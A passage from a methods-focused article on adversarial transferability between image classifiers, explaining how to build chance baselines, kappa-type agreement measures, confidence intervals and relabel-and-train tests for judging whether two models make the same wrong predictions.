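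These results concern the target model's label and the true class, so they do not show how often the two models agreed. Both attacks aimed at a selected wrong class. Ozbulak and colleagues define transfer as untargeted when the target model's label is neither that class nor the true one. The pattern in these cases shows which wrong classes the target model predicts when it does not make the same mistake as the surrogate.

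Waseda and colleagues built a label table for the 100 aircraft variants described earlier, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target model. They sorted the variants by manufacturer and left out same mistakes, where both models give the same wrong label. After an untargeted one-step attack, the two wrong labels tended to come from the same manufacturer. For example, the models might predict two different Boeing variants. After a targeted one-step attack, the two labels came from different manufacturers more often. Same mistakes were also fairly rare under targeted attacks (6.0% to 9.8% of joint errors).

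Waseda and colleagues interpret the untargeted pattern as a sign that the two models associate the same non-robust features with different but similar classes. They suggest that targeted attacks, being harder, rely more on features that only the surrogate uses. But perturbations that only erased features of the true class would produce much the same table. Under an untargeted attack, each model would predict a close relative of the true aircraft, and two close relatives often share a manufacturer. Under a targeted attack, the surrogate predicts a randomly drawn label, usually from another manufacturer, while the target model may still predict a relative of the true aircraft. The two predictions would then name different manufacturers even if the target model did not respond to any features the perturbation added.

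Comparing the target model's label with the true class would help separate these accounts. If VGG-16's different mistakes under targeted attack are mostly variants from the true manufacturer, erasure is enough to explain them. If they are mostly variants from the intended label's manufacturer, the perturbation has probably transferred some features of the intended class. Large manufacturers need the same correction as large WordNet groups, since a manufacturer with 20 of the 100 variants would account for about a fifth of labels chosen at random.

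### Labels that collect errors from many classes

The best-known heavy columns are the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with universal perturbations. For each class, they drew an arrow to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of that class's perturbed images. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster pointed to a single label. The researchers had not specified any of these labels when searching for the perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) has a similar map in which, as in the invented table above, related classes cluster together and a few labels collect far more errors than the rest.

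A heavy column has at least two possible causes. The model may fall back on one label whenever something disturbs a picture, or the perturbation may itself look like that class to the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' guess that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space is closer to the first explanation. *FG-UAP* (2022), which studies another kind of universal perturbation, supports the second. For every network tested, the most frequent wrong label was the label the network gave to the perturbation alone. If the perturbation does look like the class, a heavy column may be evidence of class features, at least for the network under attack.

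The favoured label can also change with the strength of the attack, which is hard to explain by a fixed fallback label. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) perturbed ImageNet pictures with a small image filter (9 or 25 numbers per colour channel) that they tuned to cause errors. With a faint perturbation, 39.1% of a ResNet-50's wrong labels were "window screen", and no other label exceeded 1.6%. With a stronger one, the most common wrong labels were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The five most common wrong labels for the two strengths did not overlap.

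Different networks' errors can concentrate in different predicted classes. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added computed fog to aerial photographs from 21 land-use classes and tabulated the true class against the predicted one for each of several networks. ResNet-50's errors were concentrated in "golf course" and DenseNet-201's in "river". But every network classified most pictures of chaparral, a dense shrubland, as "forest". The obvious explanation for the chaparral errors is that chaparral resembles forest, whereas the "golf course" and "river" errors seem to depend on the network or on the fog computed for it.

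If two such networks were given the same perturbed pictures and kept these preferences, their label table would have a large count in the "golf course" row and "river" column. That count would lower the same-mistake share even if the networks had many features in common. A preference common to both networks would raise that share.

Whether errors concentrate in one predicted class also depends on the type of data, so results from one type are a poor guide to another. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) examined models trained on adversarial examples to classify hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light for each pixel. The models misclassified examples from several classes as the same class. In the PaviaU dataset, for example, a disproportionate share of the examples misclassified as "meadows" were bare soil. The paper found no such pattern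 for ordinary photographs.

None of this establishes how often heavy columns transfer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that GoogLeNet's perturbation changed the labels of 39% to 46% of pictures on five other networks. Warnecke and Rieck report that, at the stronger setting, the filter tuned on ResNet-50 was 93% as successful against a VGG network as the VGG's own filter, and 50% as successful at the weaker setting. These overall rates don't show which wrong labels the second network gave. Much recent work has the same limit. For example, Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives one success rate per attack and target model.

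### How many errors a class needs

Splitting the results by class leaves few joint errors in each. If n joint errors in a class have a same-mistake share p, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30 joint errors and a share of 63%, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 80%. For all 676 joint errors in Waseda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the margin is under 4 points.

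Halving the margin to 5 points at the same share takes four times as many joint errors, or about 360 per class. In that example only 13.5% of pictures led to joint errors, so the analyst would need about 2,650 pictures of each class, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000. A stronger attack would produce more joint errors, but it could also change the share.

Many test sets are too small to break down by class. *Defense That Attacks* uses 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two per class, so a class can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The aircraft test set has 3,333 pictures, about 33 per variant, to fill a label table of 10,000 cells. Zhuang and colleagues had 20 test pictures per class. Even if a network classified all 20 chaparral pictures as "forest", the true rate could be as low as about 84%.

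The simple margin breaks down for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. If none of 10 joint errors match, it gives a margin of zero, as though the analyst were certain. Wilson's interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 matches out of 10, it runs from 0% to 28%. For 19 out of 30, it runs from 46% to 78%.

Both formulas assume that the errors are independent, which fails when several adversarial examples are made from one picture. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each example, they computed the fraction of networks it fooled. The standard deviation of this fraction was 0.45 over all 10,000 examples but averaged 0.19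 among examples made from the same picture. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.18 and 0.02. Roughly four-fifths of the variance in the CIFAR-10 test therefore came from differences between pictures, so the 10,000 examples gave little more information about transfer in general than the 100 pictures they came from.

This changes how to read borderline results, such as the one for mechanisms in Ozbulak and colleagues' study, where 45 of 2,814 examples stayed in the group. If the examples were all independent, the Wilson interval would be 1.2% to 2.1%, just above the 1.1% expected by uniform chance. But they came from only 219 pictures. In the worst case, where each picture counts as one observation, the interval is 0.6% to 4.3%, so the excess over chance is no longer clear.

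A better method is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole pictures. The analyst draws pictures at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeps every example made from each picture drawn, and recomputes the share. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Comparing many classes also means that some will stand out by luck. Suppose ten classes all have a true share of 63% and 30 joint errors each. The highest and lowest observed shares will still differ by about 27 points on average, so a chart of the results would seem to show that some classes transfer much better than others.

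An overall test should therefore come first. For each class, the analyst squares the difference between its share and the pooled share p, multiplies by the number of joint errors in the class, and divides by p(1 − p). If all ten classes have the same true share, the sum of these terms averages about 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. A sum below 16.9 gives no good reason to discuss individual classes. This test also assumes independent errors, so it should use one example per picture.

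If the overall test finds differences, the analyst can test each class at a stricter level than the usual 5%. At 5%, testing 100 classes with no real effects would produce five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each class is tested at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it widens the margin for a class with 30 joint errors from 17 to about 31 points, so real effects will often go undetected.

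The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the classes from smallest p-value to largest, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. With 100 classes, it finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/100, and reports every class up to that rank. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported classes will be false alarms. This suits a first search for unusual classes, while Bonferroni is safer for a claim about one particular class.

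The same corrections apply to the label table, with one test per cell. Testing a few blocks or columns that the analyst chose in advance is usually better. If the idea for a block came from the table itself, the analyst can look for patterns in half of the pictures and test them on the other half.

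## Working out how much agreement chance would produce

A same-mistake share of 63% is evidence that two models have something in common only if unrelated models would agree less often. How often unrelated models agree depends on what "unrelated" means. It could mean that the models have nothing in common, or that both have learned that cats look like dogs but share nothing else. The baselines below run from weakest to strictest, each treating one more rival explanation as part of chance.

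### Uniform guessing

With K classes, a model that errs has K − 1 wrong labels to choose from. If the target model chooses among them evenly and independently of the surrogate, the two labels match at a rate of

1/(K − 1)

For CIFAR-10, the chance agreement rate is one in nine. The formula holds as long as at least one of the two models spreads its wrong labels evenly. For example, if the surrogate labeled every cat "dog" and the target model's wrong labels were spread evenly, the two would still match one time in nine.

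Kim and colleagues used this baseline for language models. On questions with four options, models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. On a second set, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Most of the gap between the two agreement rates comes from the number of options. Subtracting the chance rate from each agreement rate and dividing by one minus the chance rate gives 0.40 for the first set and 0.34 for the second.

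Almost every pair of models exceeds this baseline, because hardly any classifier spreads its errors evenly. In Kim and colleagues' data, 97.5% of pairs exceeded it on the first set, and all pairs did on the second.

### Each model's own label frequencies

The next baseline allows for favourite labels. Suppose there are n joint errors. The observed agreement P_o is the diagonal total of the label table divided by n, which is the same-mistake share. Let p_i be the fraction of joint errors in which the surrogate gives label i, and q_i the same fraction for the target model. If the models chose independently, both would give label i in a fraction p_i·q_i of cases, so the chance agreement is

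P_e = Σ p_i·q_i

A gap of ten points means more when chance agreement is 85% than when it is 10%, because only 15 points were available. Cohen's kappa, a measure that social scientists use to compare human raters, therefore divides the gap by the room above chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for anything lower.

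Suppose each model predicts "dog" in 80% of joint errors and each of two other labels in 10%. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If the observed agreement is 70%, then κ = 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12. The same 70% would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared weakness if it were compared with the 11% expected from uniform guessing over nine wrong labels.

The correction removes only preferences that both models share. In the invented label table of the previous section, the target model predicted "frog" in 108 of 300 joint errors, but the surrogate used its five labels equally often. Chance agreement is then one in five, however uneven the target model's column totals are, and κ = (0.587 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.48. More generally, P_e can't exceed the largest p_i. If no label makes up more than 20% of the surrogate's errors, chance agreement of this kind is at most 20%.

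Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a concrete meaning. Imagine that the target model copies the surrogate's label in a fraction c of cases and otherwise draws a label independently, with the same frequencies as the surrogate. The observed agreement is then

P_o = c + (1 − c)·P_e

Solving for c gives exactly the formula for kappa. A kappa of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a target model that copies 12% of its labels. When the two models' frequencies differ, kappa is the copying rate multiplied by

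(1 − Σ p_i²) / (1 − Σ p_i·q_i)

Suppose the surrogate's labels split 80/10/10 and the target model's split 40/30/30. The factor is then 0.34/0.62, or 0.55, so if the target model copies 30% of its labels from the surrogate, kappa is only 0.16. The factor is 1 if the surrogate uses all its labels equally often, which is another reason to draw intended labels at random.

### Label frequencies within each true class

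Pooled frequencies miss a large source of agreement. For example, two true classes might each have 100 joint errors. For the first class, each model gives label X 90% of the time and label Y 10% of the time, independently of the other. For the second class, the percentages are reversed.

| | Both X | Both Y | One X, one Y | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First true class | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
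| Second true class | 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 82 | 36 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |

Within each class, the surrogate's label for a picture is independent of the target model's. Pooling the classes makes the two labels look equally likely for every picture, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The target model copies none of its labels, but reading kappa as a copying rate would imply that it copies nearly two-thirds of them.

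The remedy is to compute chance agreement separately for each true class and average the results:

P_e = Σ_c w_c Σ_i p_i|c · q_i|c

Here w_c is the fraction of joint errors whose true class is c, and p_i|c and q_i|c are the two models' label frequencies within that class. In the example, this gives a chance agreement of 82% and a kappa of zero.

Pooling has a second, smaller flaw. When both models misclassify a picture, neither has given its true class, so only K − 1 of the K labels in the pooled table are possible. If the classes are balanced and both models guess uniformly at random among the wrong labels, they agree at a rate of 1/(K − 1), but the pooled frequencies predict 1/K. Kappa is then 1/(K − 1)² instead of zero. This is a negligible 0.01 for ten classes, but 0.25 for three, which is large enough to mistake random guessing for a shared weakness.

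### The runner-up label for the same picture

One cat may look like a dog and another like a deer. Two models that both detect these resemblances will agree more often than the frequencies for "cat" predict, even if the perturbation only erases the cat. A baseline that accounts for this uses the target model's runner-up label on the clean picture. If the perturbation only erases the original class, the target model should switch to its runner-up, so the expected agreement is the fraction of joint errors in which the surrogate's wrong label equals that runner-up.

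The analyst should also count matches separately for the joint errors where the surrogate's label differs from the target model's runner-up. Suppose there are 500 joint errors (invented figures), and the surrogate's label is the target model's runner-up in 300 of them. If the target model always fell back to its runner-up, the two models would agree 60% of the time. An observed agreement of 66%, or 330 matches, is only six points above that. But if 270 of those matches come from the 300 errors and 60 from the other 200, the models agreed in 30% of the cases where the fallback predicts no matches.

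The fallback label may rank below second, as Ozbulak and colleagues' finding about the top five labels suggests. A softer version of the baseline therefore uses all the clean scores. If the target model gives a clean picture probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.03 for "frog", removing "cat" and rescaling the rest gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "frog" 0.3. Expected agreement for that picture is 60% if the surrogate answered "dog" and 30% if it answered "frog". Networks' confidence scores are often too high, so it's worth checking whether the rescaled scores predict the errors the target model makes on pictures with random noise.

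### Controls with noise and with swapped perturbations

The remaining baselines require new images. In the first, the analyst adds random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation. To match the size of a one-step perturbation exactly, the analyst can move each pixel value up or down by ε at random. The direction of this noise is unrelated to any class. Liu and colleagues found that Gaussian noise never produced a successful targeted example, even on the model they were attacking.

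Because noise causes few errors, the same-mistake share is a poor way to compare it with an attack. For example, an attack on 1,000 pictures might produce 148 joint errors, 93 of them matches (63%), while noise produces 6 joint errors, 4 of them matches (67%). The noise looks as good as the attack only because the few pictures it affects were already borderline and both models ranked the same wrong class second. Comparing the number of matches over all 1,000 pictures shows the difference, since the attack produces 93 and noise produces 4.

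Noise may also lack the spatial patterns of a real perturbation, but swapping perturbations between pictures keeps them. The analyst takes the perturbation that changed one cat picture's label to "dog" and adds it to another cat picture, whose own perturbation was meant to produce "truck". If both models now label the second picture "frog", a pattern of this general kind is enough to produce that label, and the match counts as chance agreement. If both label it "dog", the perturbation has produced its original label on a new picture, as shared class features would, so the analyst should not count the match as chance.

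| Baseline | Rival explanation it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(K − 1) | Evenly spread guessing | Do the labels match more often than random picks? |
| Label frequencies | Favourite labels common to both models | Does the surrogate's label help to predict the target model's? |
| Frequencies within each true class | Typical confusions of each class | Does it still help when the true class is known? |
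| Target model's runner-up | Erasure of the true class | Do the models agree on labels other than the target model's own fallback? |
| Noise of equal size | General damage to the picture | Does the direction of the perturbation matter, or only its size? |
| Swapped perturbations | Patterns common to all perturbations of this type | Would another picture's perturbation produce the same match? |

### Error consistency, misclassification agreement and CAPA

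Three published measures each give a single number that is corrected for chance. They compare different things and can give very different results for the same attack.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. It ignores which label each one gives and compares only right with wrong. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent observers would be both right or both wrong at a rate of

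a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will therefore both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures. Error consistency is the kappa score calculated from this rate and the observed one. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest value, 0.79, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks with quite different designs.

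Error consistency has a serious drawback as a measure of transfer. The usual filter keeps only adversarial examples that fool the surrogate, so the surrogate's accuracy on them is zero. The observed and expected rates of agreement are then both 1 − a₂, where a₂ is the target model's accuracy, and error consistency is zero however well the attack transfers. Klein and colleagues prove more generally that if one model is always right or always wrong, error consistency is zero regardless of the other model. To use the measure, an analyst has to keep the failed attacks, and the result will show whether the images that resist the attack on one model also resist it on the other.

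Anything that makes the same pictures hard for both models raises error consistency, because the numerator of its formula is twice the covariance between the two models' right-or-wrong records. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) describes the measure as a chance-corrected covariance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that on three sets of language-inference questions, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items, where far fewer than one would be expected if the models were independent. The paper points out that this could happen because some items are harder than others, even if the models share no specific error.

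Misclassification agreement takes the predicted labels into account. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) motivate it in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* with two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. The measure is Cohen's kappa on the label table of joint errors, with each model's pooled label frequencies as the baseline. It is the natural summary of a label table, but it still has the flaw of pooling, so the two-class example above would score 0.64.

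The same paper also compares the two models' error distributions within each true class, without matching their answers picture by picture. In the two-class example, these distributions are identical even though the models' answers to individual pictures are unrelated. A pooled kappa mixes whether the models confuse the same classes with whether they agree about particular pictures. Reporting the distribution comparison beside a within-class kappa separates the two.

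Error consistency can also be high when misclassification agreement is low, and vice versa. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested people and 31 models on distorted photographs. When the contrast was very low, people had high error consistency with one another but low misclassification agreement. They failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. One of the warping distortions produced relatively low error consistency but very high agreement on the wrong label. The researchers suggest that some distortions leave a "false lead" in the picture that draws different observers to the same wrong class.

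CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) uses the models' full probabilities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed it for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They object that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and that the top label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. For each picture, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every label and adds up the products. Suppose the surrogate gives a perturbed cat picture probabilities of 0.1 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "frog", and the target model gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Their top labels differ, but the sum is 0.01 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is the probability that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

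The average overlap takes the place of P_o in the kappa formula. The chance term is

P_e = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(K − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct label. The second part spreads wrong answers evenly. That suits multiple-choice questions, where option A has no fixed meaning and so can't be a favourite class. For image labels it is the weakest baseline of all, and two models that both overuse "frog" will score too high. Goel and colleagues mention a variant with a separate frequency for each class, which would suit label tables better.

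CAPA also depends on confidence. Two identical copies of the surrogate above would have an overlap of only 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.46 on that picture, because each spreads its probability over several labels. A difference in CAPA between two attacks may therefore reflect the models' confidence on the perturbed pictures. Giving each model's top label a probability of 1 removes this dependence but discards the information in the original probabilities.

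Waseda and colleagues' counts for the CIFAR-10 attack with random intended labels show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | Single surrogate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Same-mistake share | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| CAPA, top labels, joint errors only | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| CAPA, top labels, all examples that fooled the surrogate | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Error consistency, same examples | 0 | 0 |

On joint errors, both average probabilities for the correct label are zero, so CAPA reduces to the share corrected for uniform guessing. On all the examples that fooled the surrogate, each picture that the target model still labels correctly counts as a disagreement, which lowers the score to 0.08. Both figures are correct, but a CAPA score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the set of pictures it was computed on.

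### Ceilings and wide intervals

Correcting for chance doesn't make scores fully comparable. Klein and colleagues show that error consistency still depends on accuracy. If one model is right on 90% of pictures and the other on 60%, they can agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on at most 70%. Chance would produce 58% agreement, so the highest possible score is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, even if the worse model gets every picture wrong that the better one does.

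The row and column totals of a label table also limit kappa, because the number of matches on a label can't exceed the smaller of its two totals. The invented table of 300 joint errors can have at most 252 matches, which gives a maximum kappa of 0.80. A study that compares kappas across several target models should report these maximums, because a model that gives one wrong label very often may have a low kappa for that reason alone.

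The intervals are also wide. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed a benchmark that ranks 52 networks by their consistency with people, the gap between people and networks remained, but every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

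The sample size for a label table is the count of joint errors, which is usually much smaller than the number of pictures. A high chance rate also widens kappa's margin of error, because computing kappa means dividing by 1 − P_e. In the "dog" example, with 70% observed agreement and 66% expected, 100 joint errors give a margin of 9 percentage points on the observed share but 0.26 on kappa. About 500 joint errors are needed before the kappa of 0.12 is clearly above zero.

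### A permutation test and a bootstrap

A permutation test shows whether the agreement exceeds chance without any formula for the distribution of kappa. For the within-class baseline it works as follows:

1. List every joint error with its true class, the surrogate's label and the target model's label, using one adversarial example per picture.
2. Count the matches.
3. Within each true class, shuffle the target model's labels among the pictures, and count the matches again.
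4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. Add one to the number of shuffles that gave at least as many matches as the real data, and divide by 10,001 to get the p-value.

Shuffling within each class breaks the link between the two labels for each picture but keeps how often each label occurs in that class. The average number of matches over all the shuffles is the within-class chance agreement. For the pooled table of X and Y, shuffling across both classes would produce about 100 matches out of 200, which would make the observed 164 look far above chance. Shuffling within classes produces 164 on average, so the observed agreement is no higher than within-class chance.

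Suppose four cat pictures are joint errors, and both models call the same two "dog" and the other two "frog". There are six ways to arrange two "dog" and two "frog" labels over four pictures, and only one matches the other model's labels on all four, so the exact p-value is one in six. Five classes with the same pattern would together give one in 7,776. A class adds no evidence if it has a single joint error or if either model always gives the same label, because shuffling can't change its number of matches. If most classes are like this, a large p-value means that the test had little usable data.

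The analyst can also shuffle labels only among pictures that share both a true class and the target model's runner-up class. This controls for more of the ordinary confusion between classes, but it makes the groups smaller and the test weaker.

A permutation test doesn't estimate how far agreement exceeds chance. To estimate that, the analyst can bootstrap over pictures, using the resampling scheme described earlier for class shares. Each resample needs its own label frequencies, chance agreement and kappa, because the chance term is also an estimate. To compare two attacks, the analyst should use the same resampled pictures for both and record the difference in kappa in each resample. The attacks can differ clearly even if their separate intervals overlap, because a picture that is easy for one attack is often easy for the other.

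Small samples can bias the bootstrap. Klein and colleagues found that resampled error consistencies fell below the true value when there were few trials and accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. Some resamples then contain only right or only wrong answers from one model, so their error consistency is automatically zero. Label tables have a similar problem in classes with few joint errors, where repeated draws of one picture can dominate the label frequencies.

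### Can a baseline be too strict?

A strict baseline removes class confusion that both models share, but that confusion may itself come from shared features. Suppose cats and dogs share a faint fur texture that people don't notice but two networks have both learned. Both networks will rank "dog" second for many cats, and a small perturbation that strengthens the texture will make both classify the cat as "dog". This is an ordinary case of transfer on Ilyas and colleagues' account, but the within-class baseline counts all of those matches as chance agreement. Even if the two networks in the example with X and Y had learned identical features, they would still score zero.

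The same table could also come from networks that share no non-robust features. One might confuse cats with dogs because of the fur and the other because of the ears, and any competent classifier will learn that cats are closer to dogs than to trucks. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with two sorting programs that return the same list by different methods. Similar outputs are necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. Without the strict baseline, nearly any two accurate models would appear to share class features, so claiming that a particular pair does would tell readers little.

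Both arguments hold for the matches that the strict baseline removes, so those matches are not evidence for or against shared features. Matches above the strict baseline are harder to explain without shared features. It therefore makes sense to report the excess over several baselines and to treat the difference between the baselines as unexplained agreement.

Jo and colleagues reach a similar position mathematically, proving that for any pattern of right and wrong answers across a group of models, some baseline is rich enough to make the models look independent. In their main experiment, each answer option of each question had its own difficulty, so the baseline could account for models choosing some wrong answers more often than others. For images, the extreme version would be a separate baseline for every picture, which would always predict exactly the agreement observed.

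If a true class has n joint errors, its estimated chance agreement includes, on average, 1/n of the real excess. Subtracting that estimate therefore removes about a seventh of the effect when each class has seven joint errors, and about half when each has two.

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide from theory, before looking at the results, what the baseline may explain away. When they allowed two kinds of ability instead of one in their own analysis of 451 language models, the models split into two clusters, which matched developers and model families more closely than they matched types of question. They concluded that the second kind of ability was part of the similarity they were trying to measure, so the baseline should not explain it away.

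In adversarial transfer, the comparison a study needs depends largely on its purpose. The raw same-mistake ratio is enough to judge whether a backup model will repeat the first model's wrong answer, since a shared error does the same harm whatever its cause. To support the claim that perturbations carry class features, a study has to exceed the runner-up baseline, or at least show matches where the runner-up differs.

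The source of the confusion rates also matters. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, models that average many decision trees, and estimated question difficulty from those forests alone. The forests then seemed unrelated because the baseline already included everything they had in common. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of model to the estimate. Confusion rates taken only from the surrogate and target models could hide what those two models share in the same way. Rates from people who label blurred or briefly shown pictures would be a useful alternative. Their errors reflect resemblances that people can see, so a baseline built on them should leave shared non-robust features in the excess, although classes that look alike to people may well have faint patterns in common too.

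Random intended labels avoid much of this dispute. The label is unrelated to the picture when it is drawn, so the uniform, within-class and runner-up baselines are all 1/(K − 1), and the baseline from pooled label frequencies is slightly lower, at 1/K if the classes are balanced. Selecting joint errors then partly restores the link between label and picture, because easy labels are more likely to end in a joint error. With ten classes, the intended label is the target model's runner-up for one picture in nine. If those pictures produce joint errors four times as often as the rest, they make up a third of all joint errors, and the runner-up baseline rises from 11% to 33%. Even on that assumption, the 63.0% that Waseda and colleagues observed would be nearly twice what erasure predicts.

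## Testing whether a perturbation carries features of the wrong class

Two models may agree on wrong labels far more often than any of these baselines predicts, yet the cause could still be a quirk of the models unrelated to real members of the class. Suppose a faint checkerboard pattern strongly pushes two networks of the same design toward the label "dog". Adding the checkerboard to a cat picture would cause the same mistake in both, even if no photograph of a dog contains such a pattern. A feature is useful only if it correlates with the true label on ordinary pictures, and counting labels on adversarial examples can't measure that correlation.

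In the debate over adversarial examples, the checkerboard would be a "bug", and a pattern that real dogs also have would be a "feature". Ilyas and colleagues tested which of the two an attack produces by training a new model on perturbed pictures with wrong labels, then testing it on ordinary pictures with correct ones. If perturbations toward "dog" contain only checkerboards, the new model will learn to detect checkerboards and fail to recognise real dogs. If the perturbations contain a pattern that real dogs also have, the model should recognise some real dogs.

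### The relabel-and-train test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the surrogate, on the training set.
2. Choose an intended label for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the dataset's list.
3. Run a targeted attack on the surrogate toward that label, within a small size limit.
4. Store the perturbed picture with the intended label and drop the true class.
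5. Train a new model from scratch on these pairs alone.
6. Measure its accuracy on the original test set, with unaltered pictures and correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and ran the attack for 100 steps. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, changes each one by about 2.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Almost the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

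Random labels make the original picture's cues useless for predicting the label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, and if each gets a label drawn evenly from all ten classes, about 500 cats get each label. Whiskers then occur as often with "truck" as with "dog", and only the perturbation depends on the label. About a tenth of the pictures keep their correct label by chance, but this gives the true class no advantage because every other class also gets a tenth. Some later studies draw only from the nine wrong classes. Whiskers then become weak evidence that the label is not "cat", so a model that learned only from the original cues would score below 10%.

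The fixed rule is a harsher test because it labels every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". The original cues therefore predict the training label perfectly but predict the wrong class on the test set. A model that relies on them will label real cats "deer" and score close to zero. Accuracy well above 10% has to come from the perturbations, and the model has to rely on them more than on the much more visible original cues.

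| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results hold up on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the two relabelled training sets gave 55% and 44%. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the dataset groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, and 118 of those classes are dogs. Unless the researchers rebalanced the images, the average accuracies mostly measure how well the model recognises dogs.

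To help interpret the fixed-rule result, the researchers also tested the new model on ordinary pictures with shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat. It scored 16.2%, against 43.7% with the true labels, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the images they were added to. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a surrogate made robust by training on adversarial examples. Such small perturbations seldom change this surrogate's label. The result reversed, and the new model scored 5.8% with the true labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones.

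The fixed-rule result also rules out a loophole in the formal definition of a non-robust feature. A pattern such as "ears plus checkerboard" could satisfy the definition if the ears are useful and robust while the checkerboard is useless and fragile. An attack would reverse the pattern by changing only the checkerboard. The relabelled set would then link ears to the wrong class and only checkerboards to the right one, and the new model would fail on real pictures, but it didn't.

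### Learning from a perturbation and being fooled by it

A good score means that the surrogate's perturbations carry class features, but not that those features cause another model's errors. To test for that connection, Ilyas and colleagues built the next-class training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained models with the same five architectures.

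The architectures that learned more from the relabelled set were also fooled more often. This held both when any error counted as success and when the target model had to give the intended label. The second comparison is the relevant one for matching labels, because general damage to the image would rarely produce a label chosen in advance.

The trend comes from only five architectures, though. Even a perfect match between two rankings of five would occur by chance once in 120 tries, and related architectures are not independent cases. Some architectures may also learn more from any training set of this size. Comparing each architecture's score with its accuracy after ordinary training would show whether this explains part of the trend.

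### One perturbation, two labels

Waseda and colleagues adapted the test to check their suggestion that different mistakes arise when one perturbation carries features of two classes.

They began with two trained models, F₁ and F₂, and drew two random labels for each training picture, t₁ and t₂. Their attack searched for a single perturbed picture x′ that sends each model to its own label, by minimising the sum of the two losses:

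L(F₁(x′), t₁) + L(F₂(x′), t₂)

The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as F₁, a VGG-16 as F₂ and a perturbation length limit of 1.0. It made each model output its intended label on 95.4% of the pictures. The researchers then made two training sets from the same perturbed pictures, one with the labels meant for F₁ and the other with the labels meant for F₂. They trained new models on each set and tested them on ordinary pictures.

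| Attacked models | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
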